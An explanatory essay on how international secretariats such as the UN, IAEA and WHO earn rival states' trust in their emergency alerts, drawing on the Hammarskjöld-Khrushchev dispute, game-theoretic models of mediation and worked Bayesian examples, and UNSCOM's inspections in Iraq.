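# Impartiality of international secretariats and rival states' trust in their emergency alerts

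## International secretariats, alerts and the meaning of impartiality

An international secretariat is the permanent staff of an organization that belongs to many states and that no single state controls. The United Nations, the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, each have one. Part of their work is to warn governments of dangers that cross borders, such as an epidemic, a radiation leak or a growing risk of war. The governments that most need the warning are often rivals, and each has some reason to suspect that the staff favour the other. Diplomats have argued since 1919 about how to create a staff that both sides would believe, and the same argument would arise over any body that warned governments about dangerous artificial intelligence.

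### Who does what

An international organization belongs to its member states, which sign its founding treaty, fund it and send delegates to its governing body. This assembly or board directs the secretariat and votes on its budget and sometimes on its findings. The secretariat prepares those decisions and carries them out, and its head answers to the governing body for everything the staff do.

The rules for the United Nations secretariat are in *Chapter XV* of the organization's founding Charter. The General Assembly, where every member has a seat, appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, a smaller body that deals with war and peace and whose five permanent members each hold a veto. The Secretary-General then appoints the rest of the staff.

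People who complain that "the UN" did nothing rarely say which of these parties they mean. Guéhenno (2023), the French official who ran UN peacekeeping from 2000 to 2008, makes this point from experience in *The International Civil Servant*. The distinction matters for alerts because an impartial staff can work under a partisan governing body, and a government that distrusts that body's votes may well distrust the staff too.

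An alert is a notice from an international body that a dangerous event is under way or likely and may call for action. Suppose a reactor leaks in one country and the wind carries the plume towards a hostile neighbour. Someone has to detect the leak, with a sensor or a tip from a worker. Someone then has to check whether the reading is real, where it comes from and how bad the leak is. The head of the secretariat announces it. The neighbour's government then has to believe the announcement and act on it, by moving people out or handing out iodine tablets.

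A secretariat controls at most the detection, checking and announcement of an emergency, while governments decide whether to believe the alert and act on it. Often the secretariat controls less, because states own many of the sensors and can refuse to let inspectors in.

Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace, but it does not oblige the Council to believe him or to act. Hammarskjöld reported in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961) that legal scholars read into the Article a right to make inquiries first. António Guterres invoked it in 2023 over the war in Gaza, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter*. He warned of a humanitarian catastrophe and called for a ceasefire, which he had no power to order. The same entry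 notes that one of his predecessors, Kofi Annan, had reservations about the Article because using it can turn an administrator into a political actor.

### Impartiality, neutrality, independence

Impartiality means applying the same tests to every state, whichever state the result favours. Neutrality means not taking sides in a conflict, for example by withholding judgement on who is right. Independence means that staff are free from instructions and pressure by any single government. A secretariat can easily have one of these qualities without the others.

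An official who receives no instructions from any government, has a permanent contract and doesn't want to go home is independent, but she may not be impartial. She may have spent her life reading one side's newspapers, and may ask for two confirmations when a report embarrasses that side but only one when it embarrasses the other. A board with eight delegates from each of two hostile camps, all voting as their capitals tell them, is balanced and will probably look neutral because it will seldom agree, but none of its members is independent or impartial.

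Neutrality and impartiality require different things when the facts are more damaging to one side. In June 2022 the UN's human rights office reported scores of violations by Russian forces in Ukraine. It also listed Ukrainian positions in civilian areas and two documented reports of possible war crimes against Russian prisoners. An article in UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, considers this work impartial because the office asked the same questions about both armies and accepted uneven answers. The article argues that Guterres, who had called Russia's invasion a violation of the Charter, drew a false balance by appealing to everyone alike to end the war.

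That seems a little hard on him, because a Secretary-General also has to mediate. The 2022 deal that let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea, for example, needed Moscow's consent. A mediator has good reasons to withhold some judgements. A body that issues alerts has much less room to do so, because an alert is itself a judgement. If a reactor is leaking and the body's staff decline to say so, they have failed to give the alert.

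The remaining kind is perceived impartiality, which is how far a given government believes a body to be impartial, whether or not it is. Guéhenno recalls that in dealing with Côte d'Ivoire, where France had major interests, he knew that Ivorians would see him first as a Frenchman, however loyal he was to the UN. He therefore openly shared the work with colleagues to manage how Ivorians saw his conduct, which may have been faultless either way. Perception is also what matters when a government decides whether to believe an alert.

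Lawyers have mostly studied independence, because rules can govern it. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a lawyer who had worked for the UN and NATO, reviews the staff rules and codes of conduct of 35 organizations. All of them accept the principle of independence, but they apply it so differently that some forbid practices that are normal in others. Tavadian argues that an organization cannot ensure that its staff act impartially unless they are independent, and that states will not trust it unless it is impartial. Independence is plausibly necessary, then, but the example of the official with the newspapers shows that it is not enough.

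### From the League of Nations to Article 100

Before the First World War, states usually handed an international office to a host government, as when the Swiss telegraph administration organized the bureau of the telegraph union. When the victors founded the League of Nations in 1919, Maurice Hankey, secretary to the British war cabinet, wanted a similar arrangement for its staff. According to the Universal Rights Group's *The independence of the international civil service 1919-2019*, he preferred officials on loan from foreign ministries for limited periods. Under his plan, the League would have had nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, taking turns to serve its Council. Lending officials in this way, now called secondment, returned in the 1990s with the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq.

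Eric Drummond, the British diplomat who became the League's first Secretary-General, wanted a staff that answered to him alone, and he got one. A report that Arthur Balfour presented to the Council in 1920 stated that staff, once appointed, were no longer servants of their own countries, and the staff rules of 1922 forbade them to seek or receive instructions from outside.

In return for this independence, Drummond kept quiet in public. He never addressed the League's Assembly, and in the Council he spoke like the secretary of a committee. He carried messages between governments in private but took no action in a dispute if any side objected. A public warning that embarrassed a member would have been outside the job as he understood it.

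In 1945 the drafters of the UN Charter kept the League's rule on instructions and added to it. Article 100 has two halves:

- The Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as international officials.
- Every member state undertakes to respect the international character of their work and not to try to influence them in it.

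The duty on governments was new. Fascist Germany and Italy had shown in the League years how national pressure could weaken an official's loyalty, and a rule that bound only the official did little to prevent this. The Soviet Union was one of the four powers that sponsored the Article.

Article 100 of the UN Charter is narrower than its reputation suggests. It protects independence but does not mention impartiality, and it sets no penalty for a government that breaks it. UN Today points out that the word "impartiality" appears nowhere in the Charter and comes from the staff regulations.

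Governments began testing the secretariat's independence at once. During the UN's preparatory talks in London, one delegation proposed that a government should have to consent before the UN hired any of its nationals, so that it could have confidence in them. A large majority rejected the proposal. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of US citizens on the staff. The Secretary-General replied that dismissing someone merely because a government suspected them would amount to taking instructions. This is Hammarskjöld's account, and he was defending the institution he led, but it is a reminder that the pressure did not come only from Moscow.

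### The dispute of 1960 and 1961

The Charter also made the Secretary-General's job more political than it had been under Drummond. Article 98 lets the Assembly and the Council assign the Secretary-General political tasks. In July 1960 the Council used a single paragraph to authorize Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swede who then held the post, to give the newly independent Congo military assistance in consultation with its government. The province of Katanga had already declared its secession. The central government soon split into rival centres, each with supporters among the UN's members, so almost anything Hammarskjöld did favoured one side or another.

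The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, concluded that Hammarskjöld had favoured the colonial powers. His speech to the General Assembly on 3 October 1960, recorded in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960), is abusive in places but contains an argument.

Khrushchev divided the world into three groups of states, capitalist, socialist and neutral. He said the Secretary-General interpreted and carried out every decision on behalf of all three, and that no man could do that fairly, because there are no saints. Electing a better man would not help, he argued. If the socialist countries supplied the Secretary-General, the West would have no faith in him, which Khrushchev said he would understand, and Moscow had no more reason to have faith in the West's candidate. He proposed an executive of three persons instead, one for each group. To those who predicted paralysis, he answered that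 the three would have to find decisions that took account of everyone's interests, and that one-sided decisions were worthless anyway, since the West could no longer impose them by force.

Hammarskjöld replied the same afternoon. In *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov* (1960), as a Swedish archive titles the speech, he said that the issue was an institution rather than a man. He argued that if he resigned, the Soviet Union would accept no successor, only an arrangement that would leave the UN without an effective executive. He said he would stay for the sake of the other members, which, unlike the great powers, needed the UN to protect them.

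Hammarskjöld gave a fuller answer at Oxford on 30 May 1961. The American columnist Walter Lippmann had by then reported Khrushchev's remark that there are neutral countries but no neutral men. Hammarskjöld did not vouch for this as the Soviet view, and he said that plenty of non-communists thought the same. He distinguished two senses of "neutrality". If it means that an international official must never take a stand on a political question, the Charter rules it out, because Articles 98 and 99 require such stands. If it means that no national or group interest may influence the official's actions, it is a basic duty, and one that a person with strong sympathies can perform. He has to know his sympathies and check himself against them, as a judge does. Two weeks later Hammarskjöld told the press that there may be no neutral man, but there is neutral action, which amounts to impartiality.

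### Would three heads have worked?

Khrushchev's point about symmetry is a good one. A government cannot be ordered to trust a rival's candidate. *In Search of International Impartiality*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, notes the same doubt about international judges and their home states, so the suspicion is not peculiar to Moscow or to 1960. Khrushchev's evidence of bias was weaker. He inferred it largely from how warmly the West defended Hammarskjöld, but people also defend officials who are right. King Hussein of Jordan, who spoke next, pointed to an Assembly resolution endorsing Hammarskjöld's actions in the Congo. Neither man tried to answer the empirical question of how far officials favour their own side.

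Others read the plan less charitably. In a newspaper column of 7 October, Eleanor Roosevelt thought that Khrushchev lacked a majority of the votes and wanted a majority's influence (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1960). She may have been right, but a self-interested proposal can still be sound.

Khrushchev's proposal for a three-person executive, with one member from each camp, assumes that nobody can weigh the three camps' interests fairly. If so, three people cannot do it either and can only bargain. Bargaining is a reasonable way to decide who commands an international army, one of Khrushchev's own examples, but a poor way to establish whether a reactor is leaking. Guéhenno describes the likely result as impartiality decaying into neutrality, with the pressures on the staff cancelling each other out.

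Three vetoes would also slow alerts. Khrushchev did not say in his speech of 3 October that each of the three heads would hold a veto, but the United Nations describes the plan that way, and it is hard to see how else the plan could have protected each group's interests. An Article 99 alert needs only one person's opinion, but with three vetoes it would have to wait for the slowest of three people to agree. Suppose each head takes a day on average to agree, independently of the others, and is as likely to agree in any one hour as in the next. The average wait for all three is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 days, or about 44 hours. If each head approves nine sound alerts in ten, again independently, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, would be issued.

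Those figures overstate how well the scheme would work, because the refusals would not be independent. The head most likely to refuse is the one whose own camp has had the accident, so the blocked alerts would be the ones a rival most needs. Governments also could not tell whether silence meant an all-clear or a veto. Other voting rules have their own drawbacks. If any one head could issue an alert alone, and each did so wrongly in 5 per cent of quiet periods, there would be false alarms in 14 per cent of those periods. If two heads could outvote the third, Moscow's original complaint would still apply.

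Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, spoke later that morning. India was a leading member of the neutral group to which Khrushchev was offering a third of the executive. Nehru agreed that the UN's structure was unfair to Asia and Africa, but he did not want the executive weakened. He told the Assembly that if it split and pulled in different directions, it could not work adequately "or with speed".

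Khrushchev's partial answer was that states whose interests the UN ignored would refuse to recognize its decisions and rely on their own strength. By the same reasoning, a warning that one camp rejects will not move that camp, whereas a warning signed by all three heads would be very hard to dismiss. That is true, and it is the best argument for the scheme, but other countries need warnings too. A small country downwind can close its schools without waiting for Moscow and Washington to agree, provided somebody tells it in time. The Charter already gave the great powers a veto over who becomes Secretary-General and over what the Security Council does after a warning, and having three heads would have added a veto over the warning itself.

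The plan failed. Hammarskjöld stayed in office until September 1961, when he died in a plane crash on a mission to the Congo, and the Charter still provides for one Secretary-General.

The weakness in Hammarskjöld's argument is that only the official can apply the test he set at Oxford, which is whether the official knows himself to be free of personal influences. His comparison with judges helps less than he thought, because litigants don't rely only on a judge's self-examination; they can read the reasons for a judgment and usually appeal it. He came closer to an answer when he listed his working methods, which included reporting to the Council as fully as circumstances allowed and consulting advisory committees of governments with opposed positions. Delegates could read his reports and dispute the reasoning, even though they could not examine his conscience.

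## When a warning from an interested party can be believed

Hammarskjöld's defence of the secretariat rested on the official's conscience. Game theorists, who study choices in which each party's best move depends on what the others do, leave conscience out. They assume that people lie when it benefits them, and ask when a listener should still believe them. Their answers matter for alerts because a secretariat that issues one nearly always wants something, if only for governments to take more care than they otherwise would.

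Cheap talk is a message that the sender can send without giving up or risking anything. The listener has to ask whether the sender would have said the same thing if it were false. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) gives everyday cases. A stranger whom you ask for the time has no reason to mislead you, and a friend who wants to meet you has a good reason not to. But a government that threatens to fight unless it gets its way would make the same threat if it were bluffing, so the threat alone should not persuade its opponent. Mobilizing an army might, because that raises the risk of war and a bluffer would hesitate to do it.

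How much a listener can learn from a speaker depends on how far their interests differ. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two views they find among economists, that such talk reliably leads to good outcomes and that it is worthless. A dictionary of economics entry with the same title, *Cheap Talk* (2018), says that the more biased an expert is, the noisier the advice. One of the remedies it gives is to ask more experts.

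### One alert in numbers

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a dangerous emergency is under way across its border. An international body that watches for such emergencies detects 90 per cent of the real ones and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet cases. The government will act once it thinks an emergency is more than 10 per cent likely, a sensible threshold if acting costs about a tenth of the damage it would prevent.

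Take 10,000 occasions like this. On 500 of them there is an emergency, and the body reports 450. The other 9,500 are quiet, and the body raises 475 false alarms. So 450 alerts out of 925 are genuine, or about 49 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, does the same sum directly:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

About half the alerts from an honest and fairly accurate body are wrong, because emergencies are rare. The government should still act on them, since a 49 per cent chance that an alert is correct is far above its threshold for acting.

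Now suppose the government thinks it 50 per cent likely that the body would sound the alarm on this occasion whatever its instruments showed. Perhaps the staff want a bigger budget, or would enjoy embarrassing the country concerned, or would just rather be safe than sorry. From such a body the government should expect an alert in 95 per cent of real emergencies and in 52.5 per cent of quiet cases:

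(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.525) ≈ 0.09

Belief reaches only about 9 per cent, so the government does nothing, even if the staff were honest and the reactor is leaking.

This government stops acting on alerts once its suspicion of the sender reaches about 42 per cent. To raise its estimate of an emergency from 5 per cent to the 10 per cent it needs to act, an alert has to be about 2.1 times as likely in an emergency as in a quiet case. The ratio is 18 for a body it trusts fully, but falls as suspicion grows. The government can therefore have considerable doubt about the sender and still act, provided that acting demands little of it. If it needed to be 20 per cent sure, a suspicion of only 15 per cent would be enough to stop it.

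Rivals can therefore respond differently to the same alert even when both calculate correctly. If one puts the chance of a fabricated alarm at 10 per cent, its belief that the emergency is real rises to about 25 per cent and it acts. If the other puts that chance at 60 per cent, its belief reaches about 7.5 per cent and it does not act.

### Suspected alarmism and suspected concealment

The government may have the opposite suspicion, that the body would keep quiet whatever it found, perhaps to spare a powerful member. This suspicion has quite different effects. The table shows how likely the government thinks an emergency is, if it initially put the chance at 5 per cent.

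| What the government suspects | After an alert | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the body reports what it finds | 49% | 0.6% |
| A 50% chance that it would sound the alarm regardless | 9% | 0.6% |
| A 50% chance that it would stay silent regardless | 49% | 2.9% |

Governments that suspect a secretariat of alarmism stop believing its alerts but can still believe its reassurances, because a body bent on raising the alarm would not have stayed silent. If they suspect it of concealment instead, they stop believing its reassurances, but its alerts remain as credible as ever because issuing one shows that the staff weren't concealing anything this time. A secretariat known for timidity will issue too few alerts, but governments have no reason to doubt the ones it does issue.

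Rival governments seldom suspect the staff of exaggerating or hiding accidents everywhere. More often, a government suspects them of exaggerating accidents in its own country and hiding those in its rival's. By the same reasoning, it should then believe an alert about its rival's reactor, take little comfort from silence about that reactor, and dismiss an alert about its own. Dismissing that alert is the worst of these responses, because the government's own engineers have to stop the leak.

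### Adding the government's own sensor

Most large states don't depend on an international body alone. They also have their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. Suppose the government in the example has a sensor that detects 70 per cent of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet cases. This sensor is less accurate than the body's, but the government knows who runs it.

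If the sensor also goes off, the government that half distrusted the alert is 40 per cent sure instead of 9, and it acts. Most of the increase comes from the sensor, which alone would have raised its confidence from 5 per cent to 27. But if the government needed to be 30 per cent sure before evacuating a city, the distrusted alert would raise its confidence past that threshold.

When its own sensor detects nothing, whether the government acts depends on the body's reputation. A fully trusted alert still leaves the government 24 per cent sure, which is enough to act on. With the half-suspected alert, belief falls to 3 per cent.

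Suspected concealment can lead a government to act on a false alarm. In the table, the belief after silence is 2.9 per cent, well below the threshold. But suppose the government's own sensor has gone off by mistake and the international body reports nothing. If the government trusts that silence, its belief falls from 27 per cent to about 4 and it stands down. If it half suspects a cover-up, its belief falls only to 17 per cent and it goes ahead with an unnecessary evacuation, or with something worse if it thinks the emergency was an attack.

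This assumes that the two instruments err independently. If the body based its alert on the same satellite pictures the government used, the government would be counting one piece of evidence twice. For a state with no sensor of its own, shared raw data can partly substitute for one.

### A mediator who wants only peace

The example assumed that the government was suspicious. Game theory can also explain why it would be, and its most uncomfortable finding is about well-meaning bodies.

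Kydd's article on mediators starts in 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that the British would fight and that Washington would support them. In Haig's account, Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig's warning was true, and the British did fight. But Haig sympathized with Britain and would have wanted the Argentines to withdraw whether or not the British would fight, so Galtieri could learn little from the warning.

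In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was known to favour Serbia. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

Kydd explains the difference with a model of two states dividing something of value. The first is content with the current division. The second may be willing to fight for a larger share, but the first does not know how bad the second would find a war. A mediator has information about this that may be wrong, and tells the first state whether its opponent looks resolute or weak. The first state then makes an offer, and the second accepts it or fights.

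A state that believes its opponent is resolute offers more, which makes war less likely. A mediator that only wants to prevent war, and doesn't care how the two sides divide the prize, therefore has reason to say the opponent will fight, whatever it has learned. The state can work this out, so it ignores the report. A mediator that shares the state's wish to concede little would tell it if the opponent looked weak, so the state can believe this mediator when it urges a concession. The mediator's sympathy has to be strong enough to outweigh its fear of war, but not so strong that it is keener to stand firm than the state itself.

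A mediator who wants peace is tempted to exaggerate the other side's willingness to fight because the mediator's information may be wrong. A mediator who was certain that the other side would back down could say so without risking war.

The two cases are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Neither Haig nor Chernomyrdin was neutral, so neither case tests the surprising part of the argument. Kydd cites Andrew Stigler's counterargument that Russia's preferences were no longer aligned with Milosevic's and that the invasion threat mattered little. Serbia had also endured nearly three months of bombing by then. The argument does have some statistical support. One study of outside interventions found that neutral ones were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones, and another found that states did worse in crises when the mediator was their own ally. But as Kydd admits, many of the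 allied mediators were great powers that may have used rewards and threats as well as information.

A secretariat that cares only about safety is in the same position as a mediator that cares only about peace. If its staff suffer when an emergency goes unanswered but lose nothing from a needless evacuation, they will be tempted to sound the alarm on slight evidence, and governments will discount the alarm accordingly. This would happen even if the staff meant no harm and favoured no country.

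A secretariat can't favour two rivals at once, so bias would make it credible to only one of them. Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), looks more promising for an international body. It deals with doubts about good faith rather than resolve. Two sides would each cooperate if they were sure the other would not exploit them, and a mediator knows something about how trustworthy each is. If the sides meet only once, the mediator can build trust only if it cares about the issue, favours a moderate outcome and does not fear conflict too much. A mediator that leans to either side fails, and so does one that only wants cooperation, because it would vouch for anyone.

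Kydd (2005) concludes in an earlier draft, *The Honest Broker*, that unbiased mediators build trust best. This seems to reverse the first article, but the draft attributes the apparent disagreement among theorists largely to their definitions. "Unbiased" means indifferent to the outcome in the first article, while in the draft it means sharing each side's wish not to be cheated. The draft also compares three models of resolve and power, which use still other definitions, but in all three a mediator who cares only about avoiding war achieves nothing.

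An alert body is therefore impartial in the useful sense if it cares as much about the harm a false alarm does to every state as about the harm from a missed emergency, which is a stricter requirement than having no stake.

### The adviser, the government and the expert at home

In *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, Fang and Stone model an international body that warns a single government, so their work is closer to the subject of alerts. They ask how the World Health Organization, for instance, can warn credibly if governments assume it always favours extreme precautions.

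The model has three parties: an international organization, a government and a domestic expert. At the start, a crisis and no crisis are equally likely. The organization receives a signal that is right more often than not, and publicly announces what it saw, truthfully or falsely. The government then either sets policy itself or hands the decision to the expert, such as a health minister or the head of a radiation agency. The expert also receives a signal, which is more accurate because the expert knows local conditions better.

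The government, the expert and the organization would all like policy to match the facts. But only the government has to spend money, face angry constituents or admit a mistake when policy changes. So it fears that the expert will change policy too readily, and that the organization will issue warnings just to put the expert in charge.

An example shows that the fear is justified. Suppose the organization's signal is right 70 per cent of the time and the expert's 90 per cent. By Fang and Stone's formulas, the government will always call in the expert if a full change of policy costs less than about 0.59 of the loss from getting policy completely wrong, and never will if it costs more than about 0.91 of that loss. A warning could make a difference only between these two values.

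Suppose the cost is in that range and the organization's signal shows no crisis. If it reports this truthfully, the government leaves policy alone, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If it announces a crisis instead and the government believes it, the expert takes over and is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. The organization therefore prefers to lie. The government knows this, so it disregards any warning, even a true one. Unbiased experts at home thus make truthful warning impossible, although one might expect them to be the organization's best allies.

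If the expert may be a zealot who would order the full response whatever the evidence, a false warning could put a zealot in charge during a quiet period, which would be as bad for the organization as for the government. In the example, the organization no longer gains from lying once the chance of a zealot exceeds one in three. At an even chance, a false warning leads to the wrong policy 40 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the truth. The organization will therefore warn only when its signal indicates a crisis, and the government can believe it. However, the government must accept the risk that the expert is a zealot, and it will follow the warning only if the loss from the change is less than about 0.60.

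An expert with the opposite bias, who would leave things alone whatever happened, does not help. Giving this expert the decision does no harm in a quiet period, so the organization again loses nothing by raising a false alarm.

Fang and Stone conclude that an international body is most persuasive when it is more moderate than domestic activists. They cite WHO's warnings to China over SARS in 2003 and the International Monetary Fund's dealings with Argentina. In the early 1990s the Fund helped persuade Argentina's government that hyperinflation called for drastic measures. Domingo Cavallo, the economist who took charge, then fixed the peso to the dollar, a more radical scheme than the Fund would have chosen. A decade later the fixed rate was orthodoxy, defended by conventional politicians. The Fund repeatedly warned about budget deficits, but the government listened to Cavallo, who was back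 as minister and confident that he could avoid both default and devaluation, and the economy collapsed.

The story fits the model, though it would fit others too. Anyone who went shopping in Argentina could see hyperinflation, whereas unsustainable debt is easier to deny. The model also works only within a rather narrow range of distrust, because a government that distrusted its experts much more would not call them in at all. One objection is that authoritarian governments do not hand decisions to experts. Fang and Stone reply that their results also hold if the government only asks for advice, because in their model a government that asks would choose to follow it.

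### What a go-between can learn

Kydd, like Fang and Stone, assumes that the sender already knows something. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, use a short example to ask where that knowledge comes from.

Two countries are dividing a territory worth 1. If they fight, the first wins the whole territory with probability 0.4 (the result does not depend on this figure), and war costs it 0.1. War costs the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances, and only the second knows which. If the first country offers 0.5, the second will accept in either case, and the first will keep 0.5. If the first offers 0.1, the second will accept only if its costs are high. The first would then keep 0.9 half the time and fight the other half, with an expected payoff of 0.3 from fighting. The low offer gives it 0.6 on average, so it makes that offer and accepts an even chance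 of war.

A mediator who carries messages between the capitals, hoping to pass on the truth, does not help. A second country that dreads war will say that it is ready to fight, because it gets 0.5 if the first country believes this and 0.1 if it doesn't. A country that really is ready to fight says the same, so the mediator learns nothing. If nobody would believe the mediator anyway, the second country could safely tell the truth, but that would not help either. Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds, whatever the mediator's sympathies, for any bargaining in which each country can always reject a settlement and fight, and in which the uncertainty is about the costs of fighting. A mediator who knows only what the parties have said can achieve only what they could have achieved by talking directly.

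A mediator with outside information can do more. In 1990, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, the American envoy Robert Gates told both governments what American intelligence and war games suggested about the consequences of a war.

The evidence supports this, with some gaps. According to Fey and Ramsay, the political scientist Burcu Savun estimated that mediation had a 40 per cent chance of success when the mediator had a lot of independent information and about 1 per cent when it had none. But Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the parties, which also give it leverage over them. Fey and Ramsay re-examined 688 disputes from 1937 to 1984 and found that mediators who only carried messages had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. In a laboratory simulation with 212 students, message-carrying mediators did not improve the players'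 outcomes, although pairs with such a mediator agreed more often than pairs without one.

Other theorists find mediators more useful. In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani show that a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator with the power to enforce a ruling. Their mediator collects confidential information and then recommends a settlement without revealing to a strong party that its opponent is weak. The parties in their model are unsure who would win, which matters to both sides, rather than unsure about one side's private costs, so the two results do not contradict each other. In *Biased Mediation* (2025), Kim and Lee add that a biased mediator can promote peace just as well, and that the parties will accept one if the bias is not too great.

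Confidentiality is hard to combine with alerts, however. A government might tell a secretariat in private about an accident that it would never admit to its rival, but an alert would make the accident public, and the next government with an accident will be less willing to report it. A secretariat that depends on what states choose to tell it is close to the go-between's position. It is in a much better position if it has its own sensors or inspectors, and Fey and Ramsay expressly exempt the monitoring of hidden behaviour from their result.

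### How well the models fit an emergency

An emergency alert is easier to check than the reports in these models. Kydd's mediator and the go-between report on how much a government dreads war, which nobody can measure from outside, whereas a radiation leak leaves traces that other people can check. An alert is also public, so the staff can't tailor it to each rival.

Several of Fang and Stone's assumptions fit emergency alerts less well. They assume an even chance of crisis, whereas most emergencies are rare. A signal that is right 70 per cent of the time would raise the probability of a crisis from 5 per cent to only 11 per cent, so their logic still applies but with different thresholds. They also assume that the domestic expert knows more than the international body, which is plausible for an outbreak at home but much less so for an accident inside a rival's closed facility. Finally, they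 assume that the government has time to replace a minister, but a government downwind of a reactor accident may have only a few hours to act.

The largest difference is that alert bodies expect to issue more than one alert. None of the models assumes that officials value honesty for its own sake, but a body that wants states to listen to its next alert has a practical reason to tell the truth in this one. In Kydd's draft, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheats, and the published article finds that the wish to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias. Similarly, the organization in Fang and Stone's model wants policy to match the facts partly because people will judge its advice once the facts are known.

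This discipline is probably weak for rare emergencies. The honest body in the worked example issues an alert on about 9 per cent of occasions. If each occasion is a year, the head of a secretariat who serves for five years is more likely than not to leave office without issuing one. Even after an alert, it may never become clear whether it was justified, because if an evacuation or a shutdown works, nobody can be sure what would have happened without it.

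An honest body can also lose a government's trust after one false alarm. Suppose a government thinks it 10 per cent likely that a body always sounds the alarm when a particular country is involved, and the body then issues a false alert about that country. When there is no emergency, an honest body would issue an alert 5 per cent of the time and an alarmist one every time, so by Bayes' rule the government's suspicion rises from 10 per cent to 69. The next alert about that country will raise the government's belief that the emergency is real to only about 7 per cent, and it will not act. An alert that proves right does not restore trust, because an alarmist body would have issued it too. Letting the government see the readings behind the false alarm would help it tell an honest mistake from an invented alarm.

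## Weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Between 1991 and 2003, two international bodies searched Iraq for banned weapons, and each lost the trust of a different government. Iraq accused the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), most of whose experts were on loan from national governments, of spying for the United States. The United States accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has a permanent secretariat in Vienna, of overlooking what Iraq hid, and both accusations were partly true.

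The inspections were part of the settlement of the Gulf War. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early in 1991. In April 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq could not freely export oil until the Council agreed that it had done so, which made the inspectors' findings worth billions of dollars a year to Iraq.

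### Loaned experts and a standing secretariat

The Council created UNSCOM, led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. In *Rolf Ekeus*, an interview with Jean Krasno (1998), he said he had expected the work to take six months. He started with no staff. Most of the few people who know how to fill a warhead with nerve gas work for governments, so governments lent him their specialists and usually kept paying them. The specialists agreed to take no instructions from their governments, but those who would soon return to national weapons laboratories had reason to keep their employers' interests in mind.

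The Security Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, who was Swedish like Ekeus. Ekeus said that assigning it to the Director General rather than the Agency kept the IAEA's governing bodies from bargaining over the inspections. Blix formed an action team from his own staff and some outsiders. UNSCOM had the stronger position because only Ekeus could choose which undeclared sites to search, including nuclear ones.

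Ekeus thought that the IAEA presumed Iraq innocent until proven guilty, while UNSCOM presumed the reverse. The IAEA had already failed badly in Iraq. Before the war its inspectors had visited the declared nuclear facilities a couple of times a year, counted the material and assessed the country favourably. They had no mandate to inspect other sites, where Iraq was running a large weapons programme. In 1991 UNSCOM used information from some governments to send IAEA inspectors to undeclared sites. To their surprise, Iraqi guards blocked them, but the inspectors eventually found components for making nuclear weapons. Ekeus said that the IAEA wanted to play down its failure, but he ran the rival body and admitted that he was guessing. American officials were still citing the failure twelve years later.

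By the end of the 1990s, the IAEA was closer than UNSCOM to finishing its work. A review panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Amorim reported in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999) that the IAEA had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme and had removed the last weapon-usable material by February 1994. UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of 819 imported long-range missiles and had supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. It still had critical gaps in its knowledge of the biological weapons programme, whose full existence Iraq had concealed until 1995. The review was partly a self-assessment, since 14 of the panel's 20 members came from the two bodies, as Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Still, loaned experts had evidently destroyed many weapons.

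Money was a constant worry at UNSCOM. The United States refused to let the UN's ordinary budget pay for it, so Ekeus travelled to Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany to ask for cash and equipment. He also drew on frozen Iraqi assets. Late in 1993 the United Nations reported that UNSCOM had about $1 million left, enough to last until the middle of January. Ekeus once signed six-month staff contracts with two months' money in the bank. Although this arrangement left UNSCOM dependent on governments for money, aircraft and people, he came to prefer it because it freed him from the UN's own administrators, who he thought would have attached conditions to every dollar.

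### Why UNSCOM needed national intelligence

Inspectors who visit only the sites a government lists see only what it chooses to show. UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own, so it needed outside intelligence to find the other sites. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) traced the inspectors' successes to intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and reported that the inspectors were running out of leads. The United States had more of this intelligence than anyone else and was keen to supply it.

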